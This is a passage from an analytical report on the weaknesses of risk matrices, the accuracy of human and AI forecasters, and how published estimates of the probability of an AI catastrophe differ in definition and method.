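Even this matrix can't reliably rank most pairs of risks. If risks are spread evenly across the grid, two chosen at random have a 10 in 81 chance, or about 12%, of being one red and one green, the only pairs that the colours are certain to rank correctly. A yellow risk can be smaller than a green one or larger than a red one, and two risks of the same colour can't be ranked at all. Cox put the share of pairs that typical matrices rank reliably at less than 10%.

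This is a demanding standard, since a comparison counts as useful only if it can never be wrong. Most red risks are larger than most yellow ones, and a manager who can tolerate some mistakes will find the colours more useful than the 10% figure implies. The standard matters more where a colour triggers a decision automatically.

The unique colouring also puts every event of low likelihood in green, including a catastrophe, which many organisations would refuse to accept. The US Army matrix that Wall reproduces breaks Cox's rules by using yellow for a catastrophic event that is "almost never" expected. This is reasonable if an organisation couldn't survive the event, because the expected loss then understates how badly it wants to avoid it. Wall argues that a risk rating always depends on how the decision-maker feels about each outcome, as well as on likelihood and severity, so he considers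 the colours meaningless if someone else chose them. That is too strong, because a red cell still indicates high likelihood and high severity, but he is right that the colours reflect a preference that usually nobody has stated.

### When matrices do worse than chance

Cox's most alarming result concerns risks that are less likely the more severe they are. This is common, partly because organisations work hardest to prevent the worst accidents. Take a matrix with two rows and two columns, divided at 50% and $50 million. It rates a risk "low" if both values are below the dividing lines and "medium" if one is above. Now suppose that the likelihood in percentage points and the damage in millions of dollars always add up to 75:

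| Likelihood | Damage | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | $10 million | Medium | $6.5 million |
| 40% | $35 million | Low | $14 million |
| 15% | $60 million | Medium | $9 million |

The "low" risk is the largest of the three. With these numbers, every "low" risk has a larger expected loss than every "medium" one. A manager who followed the matrix would rank every such pair incorrectly, doing worse than a coin toss, which would be right half the time.

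The example depends on a convenient straight line, so it shows that a matrix can do worse than chance, but not how often. Vatanpour and colleagues looked for the problem in real data. They took 12 infections that people can catch from donated blood, used Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996 for their frequency, and assigned each a severity from 10 to 100,000. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), as Cox's result requires.

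The matrix did better than his theory might suggest. Every infection in a yellow cell had a larger calculated risk than every infection in a green one. The researchers got a reversal only by adding invented cases from a curve they had fitted to the data. Two of these were rated "medium" with calculated risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while a real virus rated "low" had a fitted risk of 10. Vatanpour and colleagues concluded that the flaw was real but limited in practice, and they would keep matrices as one input to a decision. A dozen infections can't show how common reversals are elsewhere, especially since the severities were judgements.

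Their data did confirm another of Cox's complaints, range compression, in which very different risks get the same rating. The "low" cells contained risks whose calculated sizes differed by a factor of 1,000. A hospital that went by the rating alone would spend as much effort on the smallest of these risks as on the largest.

### Thirty papers from the oil industry

Oil companies use risk matrices for decisions about drilling, inspection and safety, and several industry standards recommend them. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, examined 30 papers that presented matrices as good practice and included an example. All 30 broke at least one of Cox's rules. Eight used a matrix in which a rare disaster in a yellow cell could have a larger expected loss than the more ordinary accidents in the red cells.

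Their main example comes from a published assessment of what could happen if a well lost fluid during drilling. Each outcome gets a likelihood rank and a cost rank from 1 to 6, and the score is the product. Most papers give the highest number to the worst category, but according to JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a summary of the study in an oil industry journal, five of the 30 number their categories the other way, so that a low score means a high risk. The choice sounds harmless, but it changes the order:

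| Outcome | Probability | Cost | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid losses | 40% | $1–5 million | 5 × 4 = 20 (first priority) | 2 × 3 = 6 (second) |
| Loss of well control | 10% | $5–20 million | 3 × 5 = 15 (second) | 4 × 2 = 8 (third) |
| Blowout | 5% | Over $20 million | 2 × 6 = 12 (third) | 5 × 1 = 5 (first priority) |

The blowout moves from last place to first even though no one's assessment of the well has changed. This can happen because the ranks are ordinal: they show the order of the risks but not how far apart they are, so multiplying them gives a meaningless result.

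The risks are easier to compare by expected loss. The expected loss from severe fluid losses is at most 40% of $5 million, or $2 million. A blowout, at a 5% probability, exceeds that if it would cost more than $40 million, and at $250 million its expected loss would be $12.5 million. The matrix can't represent this difference because its top category has no upper limit. A $20 million loss, near the category's lower boundary, falls in the same column as a $50 billion loss, roughly what the 2010 Macondo disaster cost BP.

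Thomas and colleagues also gradually changed the width of the categories. In most of the scoring arrangements they tried, small changes in the boundaries could greatly change the ranking. There is no accepted method for choosing boundaries, and many engineers use the ones in their company's manual.

They conclude that companies should stop using matrices because the faults are inherent in the structure. The arithmetic supports their claim about the faults, but they reviewed published examples, not the decisions that followed, so they can't show how much money the errors lost or how much they reduced safety. They found no scientific study in which matrices improved risk decisions. They concede that a matrix may still be better than doing nothing, since any method that makes people discuss their risks will help.

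### How people read matrices

Until recently, the argument about matrices was almost entirely mathematical. Sutherland and colleagues ran two online experiments with a total of 2,699 people, chosen to match the UK population by age and sex. Participants saw one or two imaginary flood risks, either on a matrix or in a short paragraph. Both formats used the same likelihood bands as the UK's National Risk Register.

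In the first experiment, people could read a matrix well enough. They answered an average of about 6.8 out of 8 basic questions correctly, such as which risk was more likely. They did much worse on 18 harder questions that required them to compare risks while remembering that each category was five times the one before:

| Format | Average score out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Standard matrix | 7.60 |
| Matrix with square cells | 7.20 |
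| Matrix with cells that grow towards the top right | 7.75 |
| Paragraph of text | 7.21 |

Only the matrix with growing cells was significantly better than text, though the difference was small. The standard grid was no real help for two simple risks.

Matrices did better in the second experiment, where people who saw a standard matrix averaged 13.99 out of 24 on the basic and harder questions combined, compared with 12.90 for people who saw text. Changing the category labels improved scores much more. With labels of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, people answered an average of 7.61 of the 18 comparison questions correctly. With 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, which show the fivefold steps between categories, they averaged 10.39. Some questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, and people could read those answers directly from the new labels, but the improvement remained when the researchers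 left those questions out.

The new labels also helped people who read text instead of a matrix. Those who read the paragraph with a separate key averaged 10.91, slightly more than the 10.32 averaged by people who saw a standard matrix with the same labels and key. Most of the benefit therefore came from numbers that kept their proportions, and the grid contributed little. People did slightly worse on the basic questions with the new labels, perhaps because the scale was unfamiliar.

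These results probably understate what a matrix can do, because its main attraction is showing dozens of risks at once, and nobody in the experiments saw more than two. The participants were also members of the public, most of whom had never used a matrix. But specialists may also find logarithmic scales difficult. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey in which 93% of professional ecologists correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary scales, but only 56% did so when both scales were logarithmic. The experiments tested comprehension, not whether a better matrix leads to better decisions.

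### What better design can fix

Defenders of matrices reply that most of these faults come from bad design, and they are right about several. Printing ranges beside the words reduces disagreement about what the words mean. Narrow categories at the ends of the scale preserve much more of what good forecasters know, and labels with the right proportions help readers compare risks.

However, definitions have to be exact to work. Krisper criticises a car-safety standard in which one category covers situations that occur "a few times per year" for most drivers, and the next covers those that occur once a month or more for an average driver. A situation that arises eight times a year could go in either. The choice matters because moving a borderline case down one safety level can halve the development work. Assessors also avoid the ends of a scale. Eight to Late reports an analysis by Douglas Hubbard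 in which 75% of all answers on five-point scales were 3 or 4, so a five-point scale may in practice have little more than two categories.

Logarithmic categories can also fix much of the bad arithmetic. If each step on either axis multiplies the value by ten, assessors can add the two ranks, and the total indicates the rough size of the expected loss, because adding ranks corresponds to multiplying the quantities. As long as no category is open-ended, a risk whose total is at least two higher than another's is certain to have the larger expected loss. Multiplying the ranks doesn't provide this guarantee.

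A matrix can rank two risks in the wrong order when their totals differ by only one. A 9% chance of losing $9 million is an expected loss of $810,000, and an 11% chance of losing $1.1 million is an expected loss of $121,000. The second risk gets the higher total because 11% is in the next likelihood band, while both losses are in the $1 million to $10 million band. Two risks with the same total can differ in expected loss by a factor of nearly 100. Narrower categories would shrink these errors, but no grid can remove them, because its boundaries never follow the curves of equal risk.

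Better categories also don't help an organisation add its risks together. According to an international standard quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, no set number of "low" risks can be defined as equivalent to a "medium" one. If the housing agency had 12 independent risks, each with an 8% chance of happening in a year, each would be "unlikely" on Queensland's scale. The agency would need the percentages to work out that the chance of at least one happening that year is about 63%.

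A matrix cell also does not show what the organisation should do first. A sensible budget depends on what each safeguard costs and how far it reduces the risk, and neither appears on the matrix's two axes. It may make sense to spend less on a red risk that nobody can reduce than on an amber one with a cheap remedy. Exact probabilities alone would not solve this, because someone would still have to estimate the effect of each safeguard.

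Krisper, who wants organisations to give up matrices entirely, acknowledges that some problems affect numerical methods too. An assessor who overlooks an important cause will get the wrong answer in either format. Factors that influence each other also distort both kinds of assessment, although statistical tests can sometimes reveal this in numerical data.

An organisation can avoid much of the loss without giving up its matrix by keeping the original estimates in the register and using the colours only to display them. A manager comparing risks A and B would then see a 39% chance of losing $39 million and a 21% chance of losing $41 million beside the scores of 4 and 6, and could overrule the scores. This helps only if the assessors can distinguish a 21% risk from a 39% one. In the tournament data, forecasters could reliably distinguish about six categories of probability on an average question,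 each roughly 16 percentage points wide, so a gap of 18 points was close to the smallest they could detect.

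## How accurate numerical forecasts have been, on AI and in general

Telling a 21% risk from a 39% one is useful only if the percentages are roughly right. The best evidence that people can estimate probabilities this well comes from weather forecasting. Forecasters at the US National Weather Service see the output of statistical models before giving their own probabilities, which for some kinds of weather have been more accurate than the models'. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) reviews this and other research on experts. It cites reports of good calibration in bridge, horse racing and interest rate forecasts, and of poor calibration among clinical psychologists and judges of maize.

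Wright and colleagues emphasise feedback. A weather forecaster soon learns whether it rained, has plenty of data and gets constant practice at stating probabilities. Exposure alone isn't enough. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, yet in one study they judged the frequency of certain hands no better than other people did, perhaps because they had no reason to pay attention. Feedback can also mislead. A waiter who expects small tips from customers who look stingy may serve them badly and get small tips as a result. Risk managers have the opposite problem, because acting on a forecast can prevent the event it predicted. If the housing agency responds to its 8% forecast of a leak by restricting the assistant's access to files, a year without a leak is little evidence of whether 8% was right.

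### The Good Judgment Project and Canadian intelligence

Forecasters get slower feedback on world politics than on the weather. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began a tournament in which teams of researchers estimated probabilities for the same geopolitical questions. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Don Moore, recruited thousands of volunteers. It was so far ahead after two years that IARPA dropped the other teams.

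The project also randomly assigned its volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. The training took less than an hour and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for common biases. Over four years, it improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. Teamwork also helped. In the data that Friedman and colleagues later rounded, trained people in teams had an average score 28% lower than untrained people working alone.

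Combining forecasts improved them again, for a reason that is partly arithmetic. Suppose one person gives an event 60%, another gives it 80%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.04, an average of 0.10, but the averaged forecast of 70% scores 0.09. The gain always equals the variance of the individual forecasts (here 0.01), so a crowd's average forecast beats its typical member whenever the members disagree. The project also pushed its combined forecasts away from 50%. If several people arrive at 70% for different reasons, someone who knew all the reasons would be more confident than any of them. One formula for this adjustment is

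pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

which turns 70% into about 84% when a is 2.

Superforecasters were still more accurate than regular participants when each group's forecasts were combined. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives a score of 0.146 for the superforecasters' combined forecasts and 0.195 for the regular participants', so the superforecasters' error was a quarter lower. These figures probably use the doubled Brier score, so they aren't comparable with the scores for individual forecasters. The paper also points out that superforecasters are a tiny part of a group that volunteered, and that tournament questions are much tidier than the ones organisations face. Before forecasters saw a tournament question, someone had already turned a vague worry into an event with a deadline.

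David Mandel and Alan Barnes avoided part of that problem by studying forecasts that professionals had made for their government. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), they compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what happened. Both calibration and discrimination were very good, and senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones. The main fault was underconfidence, especially on questions that were harder or more important for policy. An underconfident analyst might say 75% for events that happen 90% of the time. An organisation that keeps records can correct this by moving its forecasts closer to 0% or 100%, and when Mandel and Barnes did so, most of the error disappeared.

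The Good Judgment forecasts were made an average of 76 days ahead, and those in the Canadian reports were made months ahead. Both records are good evidence that an organisation could forecast cyber incidents over the next quarter, but not that it could forecast disasters over the next decade.

It is also unclear how far the results carry over to SaferAI's step-by-step method. SaferAI cites studies in favour of breaking questions down, but in a 1988 experiment by Wright and colleagues, probabilities calculated from simpler judgements were no better calibrated than probabilities judged directly. Multiplying the estimates for each step also magnifies any bias they share.

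### Forecasts of AI progress since 2022

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast threats to humanity. Most of its questions concern the distant future, but some asked how well AI systems would soon perform on standard tests. The table gives the probabilities that each group assigned to the results AI systems actually achieved, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

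| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for the four results gives about 1 in 32,000, and multiplying the experts' gives about 1 in 500. These would be the chances of all four occurring if the results were independent, but they were far from independent because the same improvements in language models raised all the scores. The table therefore shows something closer to one large surprise than to four, which is compatible with the forecasters being well calibrated.

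The experts did better on AI, but across all 38 resolved questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the algorithm.

AI progress also surprised forecasters in a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most expected this to happen after 2030. When the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran the test in April 2025, within months of the survey, OpenAI's o3 model had already reached that level.

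The most famous case is in mathematics, where the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of seven problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. That summer the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve another or substantially help solve one. The median answers in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved one of the remaining six, the Navier–Stokes problem, by finding a case in which the equations of fluid flow "blow up" (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*).

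The panel's low numbers partly reflect the Clay Institute's rules, under which a solution is accepted only after a journal or similar outlet has published it, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally agree that it is right. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave only 2% for 2027 because of the two-year rule, but 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median. A scorer who applies the rule must mark 2027 as a "no", so Mayland's 2% will get an excellent Brier score, even though AI found the proof more than a year before the deadline. A manager who wanted to know when AI would become this good at mathematics would have done better to ask when it would find a proof than when the Institute would accept one.

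The two-year rule can't explain every low forecast. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) writes that early in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, though the question had only 17 forecasters and counted only solutions that an AI found independently and a journal published.

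Forecasts of AI progress have sometimes been inaccurate even a few months ahead. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a software task can be, in hours of a human expert's time, for a model to complete it with 80% reliability. In the spring of 2026 the best figure was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that LEAP's experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and its superforecasters 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

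People who already expected rapid progress have done better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores a survey of 421 people, half of whom thought that machines would outperform human workers at every task by 2030:

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 is the level of human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
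| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters were nearly exact on two benchmarks and too optimistic about a third. Forecasters therefore don't always underestimate AI, and the error may depend on who is forecasting. But even this group predicted only about half the actual revenue, and it overestimated how much the public would worry.

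### What slow forecasts do to a risk estimate

A forecaster who underestimates AI progress will give a risk model dates that are too late and abilities that are too low. Late dates matter to a company deciding when its safeguards must be ready. The miss on Cybench illustrates the problem with abilities, because Cybench is one of the two benchmarks SaferAI uses to describe AI systems in its cyber models. An analyst who projected damage for the end of 2025 from a score of 62% would have assumed that attackers had a weaker tool than the one that existed.

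The biorisk study shows how large the effect could be. Its median expert gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. Suppose, very crudely, that the annual risk is 0.3% before AI reaches that level and 1.5% ever after. The cost of getting the date wrong then depends on the period in question:

| Chance of at least one such epidemic | AI reaches the level at the start of 2031 | AI reaches the level at the start of 2026 |
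|---|---|---|
| In 2028 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| From 2026 to 2035 | 8.7% | 14% |
| From 2026 to 2100 | 66% | 68% |

A five-year error multiplies the estimate for 2028 by five but hardly changes the estimate for the century. Someone who was wrong about when AI would win a mathematics medal might therefore still have a reasonable estimate of the risk by 2100. The last row assumes that the risk stays constant for 75 years, which nobody on the panel forecast.

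The estimate also depends on what attackers can do with the ability, and here forecasters have made the opposite mistake. Active Site, a non-profit organisation, gave 153 novices eight weeks to carry out laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It assigned them at random to use either the internet alone or the internet and several language models. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, asked 77 forecasters to predict how many would complete all three core tasks:

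| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The language models did not measurably help. Superforecasters, who had been the least accurate group on AI benchmarks in the XPT, were the most accurate here, and virologists were the least accurate despite knowing the most about the work. The samples were small, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

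In the Epoch survey, by contrast, forecasters gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and it did. This result suggests that forecasters expected too little danger from AI in biology, while the Active Site trial suggests that they expected too much. Both can be true, because OpenAI was rating what help its models could provide and Active Site counted how many beginners finished the work. A risk model needs both measures. If the biorisk experts' 1.5% estimate assumed that skill on a written test would soon become skill in the laboratory, the early arrival of the test skill is a reason to raise the estimate and the trial is a reason to lower it.

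Forecasters responded only slightly to the trial. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The initial 0.3% is more troubling, because it matched the earlier panel's baseline even though AI had matched the virologists months before this survey, and the earlier panel had forecast a 1.5% risk if that happened. The two panels had different members, and the new question also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion, so this isn't a clean test. But it suggests that a conditional forecast may not predict what forecasters will believe once the condition is met.

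Safeguards can also offset the risk from faster AI progress. The biorisk experts put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if AI companies also prevented misuse and DNA suppliers had to screen their customers and orders. A forecaster who underestimates both AI progress and safeguards could therefore get the total risk roughly right.

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between XPT forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks, so readers can't use the questions resolved so far to decide whether to trust high or low estimates of catastrophe. The finding also suggests that underestimating AI didn't lead directly to underestimating catastrophe, because the most accurate forecasters would then have given different estimates of long-term risk from the least accurate.

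### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have become good at forecasting. ForecastBench, a public test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions about events that have not yet happened, so the systems can't have read the answers. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best language model had a Brier score of 0.101, while superforecasters scored 0.081 (lower is better). By July 2026 the gap had nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters.

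The p-value for the leading system, Cassi's, was 0.41. If that system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least as large in the superforecasters' favour 41% of the time. The p-values for the other systems were around 0.15, so it is more plausible that the superforecasters were really more accurate than those systems but the test was too small to detect it.

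Half of the benchmark's questions come from data series such as share prices, where computers benefit greatly from being able to look up past frequencies. The rest come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often concern one-off events. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on those as well. But in *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated in August that, after allowing for the number of forecasters the benchmark had tested (527), none of them, human or AI, had beaten the market price supplied with these questions. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. An AI system could therefore reach parity on these questions largely by staying near a price set by other people.

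Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, also objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that the institute uses statistics to extend the comparison to newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* compares this to a race that the humans left two years ago. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but the institute agrees that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

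Metaculus had ten of its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same 99 questions between January and April 2026. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the bots a score of −1.25, where zero means they matched the professionals. On a yes-or-no question, that score corresponds to giving the actual outcome a probability about 1% lower, in relative terms, than the professionals did (for example, 49.4% instead of 50%). The difference was not statistically significant. A year earlier, the bots' score was −20, which corresponds to a probability about 18% lower.

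Bots have also entered the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to the public. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), Metaculus's review of its own tests, its in-house bots, which are simple systems that run one standard prompt, came 37th of 551 in the summer of 2025 and 33rd of 1,130 in the spring of 2026. Specialised bots do better, and one finished third in a recent Cup, behind two humans (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*).

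Such forecasts are also cheap. Alexander paid $8 to ask one system whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040, so the housing agency could get forecasts for all thirty entries in its register for $240. The system produced an estimate of 7% in five minutes, with 212 sources. A rival system gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. But the three estimates might agree because all three were based on the same published evidence, and nobody can score them until 2040.

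Most questions in an AI risk model are also of kinds these tests leave out. In SaferAI's models, for example, each step is conditional on the one before. Alexander writes that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought the systems had improved but were still behind the best humans, and the institute was preparing a new benchmark.

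A manager who asks what a safeguard would achieve needs a causal forecast, which is harder still. If companies put the strictest safeguards on their most dangerous models, a forecaster could correctly predict more incidents among those models, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the safeguards caused them. Nobody can replay events without the safeguards to see whether they helped. The institute is therefore testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

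Even a large benchmark has too few questions to test forecasts of rare events. The simple check that needs 300 events for a 1% forecast needs about 30,000 for a forecast of 1 in 10,000, and Metaculus's spring tournament scored 297 questions in total. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* calls for new tournaments that would keep scoring short-term accuracy while experimenting with other ways to judge long-term claims. Until such methods are shown to work, an AI system's record on next month's petrol prices is weak evidence about the accuracy of its forecast of a catastrophe, and the same is true of a person's record.

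### The missing record for qualitative registers

Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of qualitative risk registers that checks hundreds of old entries against what later happened. Neither Vatanpour and colleagues nor Thomas and colleagues scored matrix ratings against later events. Mandel and Barnes come closest, and they could score the Canadian forecasts only because the analysts had attached numbers to their judgements.

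The missed forecasts of AI progress therefore shouldn't count against numerical probabilities as such. Superforecasters recorded a 2.3% probability for the Olympiad result, so we know how unlikely they thought it was. A register that called the same result "unlikely" would have been just as wrong, but its owner could have defended the rating afterwards by saying that unlikely things happen. Advocates of numbers, however, can't claim that forecasts have outperformed registers, because nobody has compared the two fairly.

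Researchers could do such a study by testing labels with published ranges, such as Queensland's, for calibration, and even labels without ranges for discrimination. Suppose that six of the 20 risks marked "likely" in an old register happened, and four of the 80 marked "unlikely" did. The rates are 30% and 5%, so the assessors could tell more likely risks from less likely ones, whatever they meant by the words.

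Researchers who want to test the calibration of risk registers could start with the UK's National Risk Register, since it has published likelihood bands and fixed periods. The 2023 edition's two-year period for malicious attacks has passed, and its five-year period for other risks ends in 2028. Many of its risks are so improbable that one edition would yield few events, so researchers would need to combine several editions. Organisations also work hardest on the risks they rate highest, so a register that prompted good precautions could look badly calibrated because the disasters it listed never happened. Scoring residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the planned controls, would reduce this distortion, provided that someone had recorded which controls the organisation actually put in place.

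## Whether the probability of an AI catastrophe can be estimated

No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody has a track record of predicting one. Several groups have still estimated the probability, and their figures for 2030 range from 1 in 10,000 to more than 1 in 5. Much of that spread comes from differences in what they asked, whom they asked and how they combined the answers.

The oldest of the main estimates comes from the XPT, the 2022 tournament whose forecasters also underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks. The LEAP panel took up similar questions in its ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results. In September the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), the project with AI forecasters that Harford discusses. Every week, each AI model does its own web research and submits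 probabilities with a short rationale (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the first results.

The fourth estimate is from a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, reports the judgments of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk.

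| Source | Event | Whose answer | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, 2022 | AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | Median superforecaster | 0.01% by 2030, 2.13% by 2100 |
| XPT, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Median superforecaster | 0.0001% by 2030, 0.38% by 2100 |
| LEAP, May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | Median expert | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050, 5% by 2100 |
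| AIRO, September 2026 | AI is the direct cause of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity | Median of four AI models | 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050, 12.3% by 2100 |
| MIT Delphi study, September–November 2025 | One kind of AI risk causes more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage or comparable harm to society | Mean expert | At least 10% by 2030 for each of 18 risks |

The XPT, LEAP and AIRO used nearly the same event, the death of a tenth of humanity. The estimate for 2030 is 30 times as high in LEAP as in the XPT, but opinion did not necessarily shift that far in four years, because the XPT figure is from superforecasters and the LEAP figure is from AI experts. The experts were already more worried in 2022, when they put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%.

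AIRO's models give higher estimates than LEAP's experts for every date. For 2050, the four models' estimates range from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). These estimates are hardly independent, because the models all come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and can find earlier human estimates online. AI forecasters have had good results on ordinary questions, but those questions concern events a few months away.

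### What counts as a catastrophe

Estimates depend on how a catastrophe is defined. LEAP's experts gave a 2% probability to the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050, but 62% to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage. The definition can also change which group is more worried. In the XPT, superforecasters were much less worried than experts about extinction, but LEAP's superforecasters gave the smaller event 70%, higher than the experts did. Members of the public gave it 35%.

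Experts and superforecasters disagreed more about the probability of human extinction than about that of a smaller catastrophe. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gives the XPT's figures for all causes combined in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Experts put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the figures were 20% and 9%, so the experts' estimate was about twice the superforecasters', compared with six times for extinction.

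A definition that accepts either deaths or financial damage also implies a dollar value per death. LEAP's smaller event equates 50 deaths with $100 billion, or $2 billion per death. MIT's definition equates a million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. One of AIRO's thresholds, 100,000 deaths or $220 billion, implies $2.2 million per death. A single plane crash could kill enough people to meet LEAP's definition, whereas financial losses would meet MIT's far more easily than deaths would. The Delphi researchers first set the financial limit at $10 billion, then raised it because some estimates already put yearly damage above that. Losses of $20 billion a year would reach even the new limit if an expert added them up over the whole five years.

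LEAP's date for the smaller event is easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute writes that both experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance of its happening by 2031. The sentence before, however, gives a 50% chance by 2035 on the condition that the event occurs at all, and the 2031 figure appears to belong to the same set of conditional answers. If so, the experts' overall chance for 2031 is roughly 0.62 × 0.25, or 16%, and the superforecasters' is 0.70 × 0.25, or 18%. (Multiplying medians is only approximate, and the result would be a little higher if the condition also covered events after 2050.)

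The Delphi results look surprising next to that 16%. The Delphi experts gave a mean probability of 21.5% to a catastrophe from "dangerous capabilities" alone by 2030. LEAP's experts gave only 16% to AI failures of any kind causing a much smaller number of deaths, even with an extra year.

Part of the explanation is that MIT's definition includes harms that LEAP's event leaves out, such as the collapse of democratic norms or privacy. Using means may also contribute. If nine experts say 1% and the tenth says 91%, the median is 1% and the mean is 10%. Both are valid summaries, but the mean depends heavily on a few very worried people, while the median would stay the same if the tenth expert said 2%. The Delphi experts could also nominate themselves, and each rated only the risks in their own field, so the self-selection that Narayanan and Kapoor suspect may have raised the estimates.

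### Eighteen risks at 10% each

The Delphi researchers didn't ask how likely it is that at least one of the 18 catastrophes happens by 2030, and the answer depends on how the risks are related. Suppose each has a 10% chance. If they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If they overlapped completely, so that one disaster counted under all 18 headings, it would be 10%.

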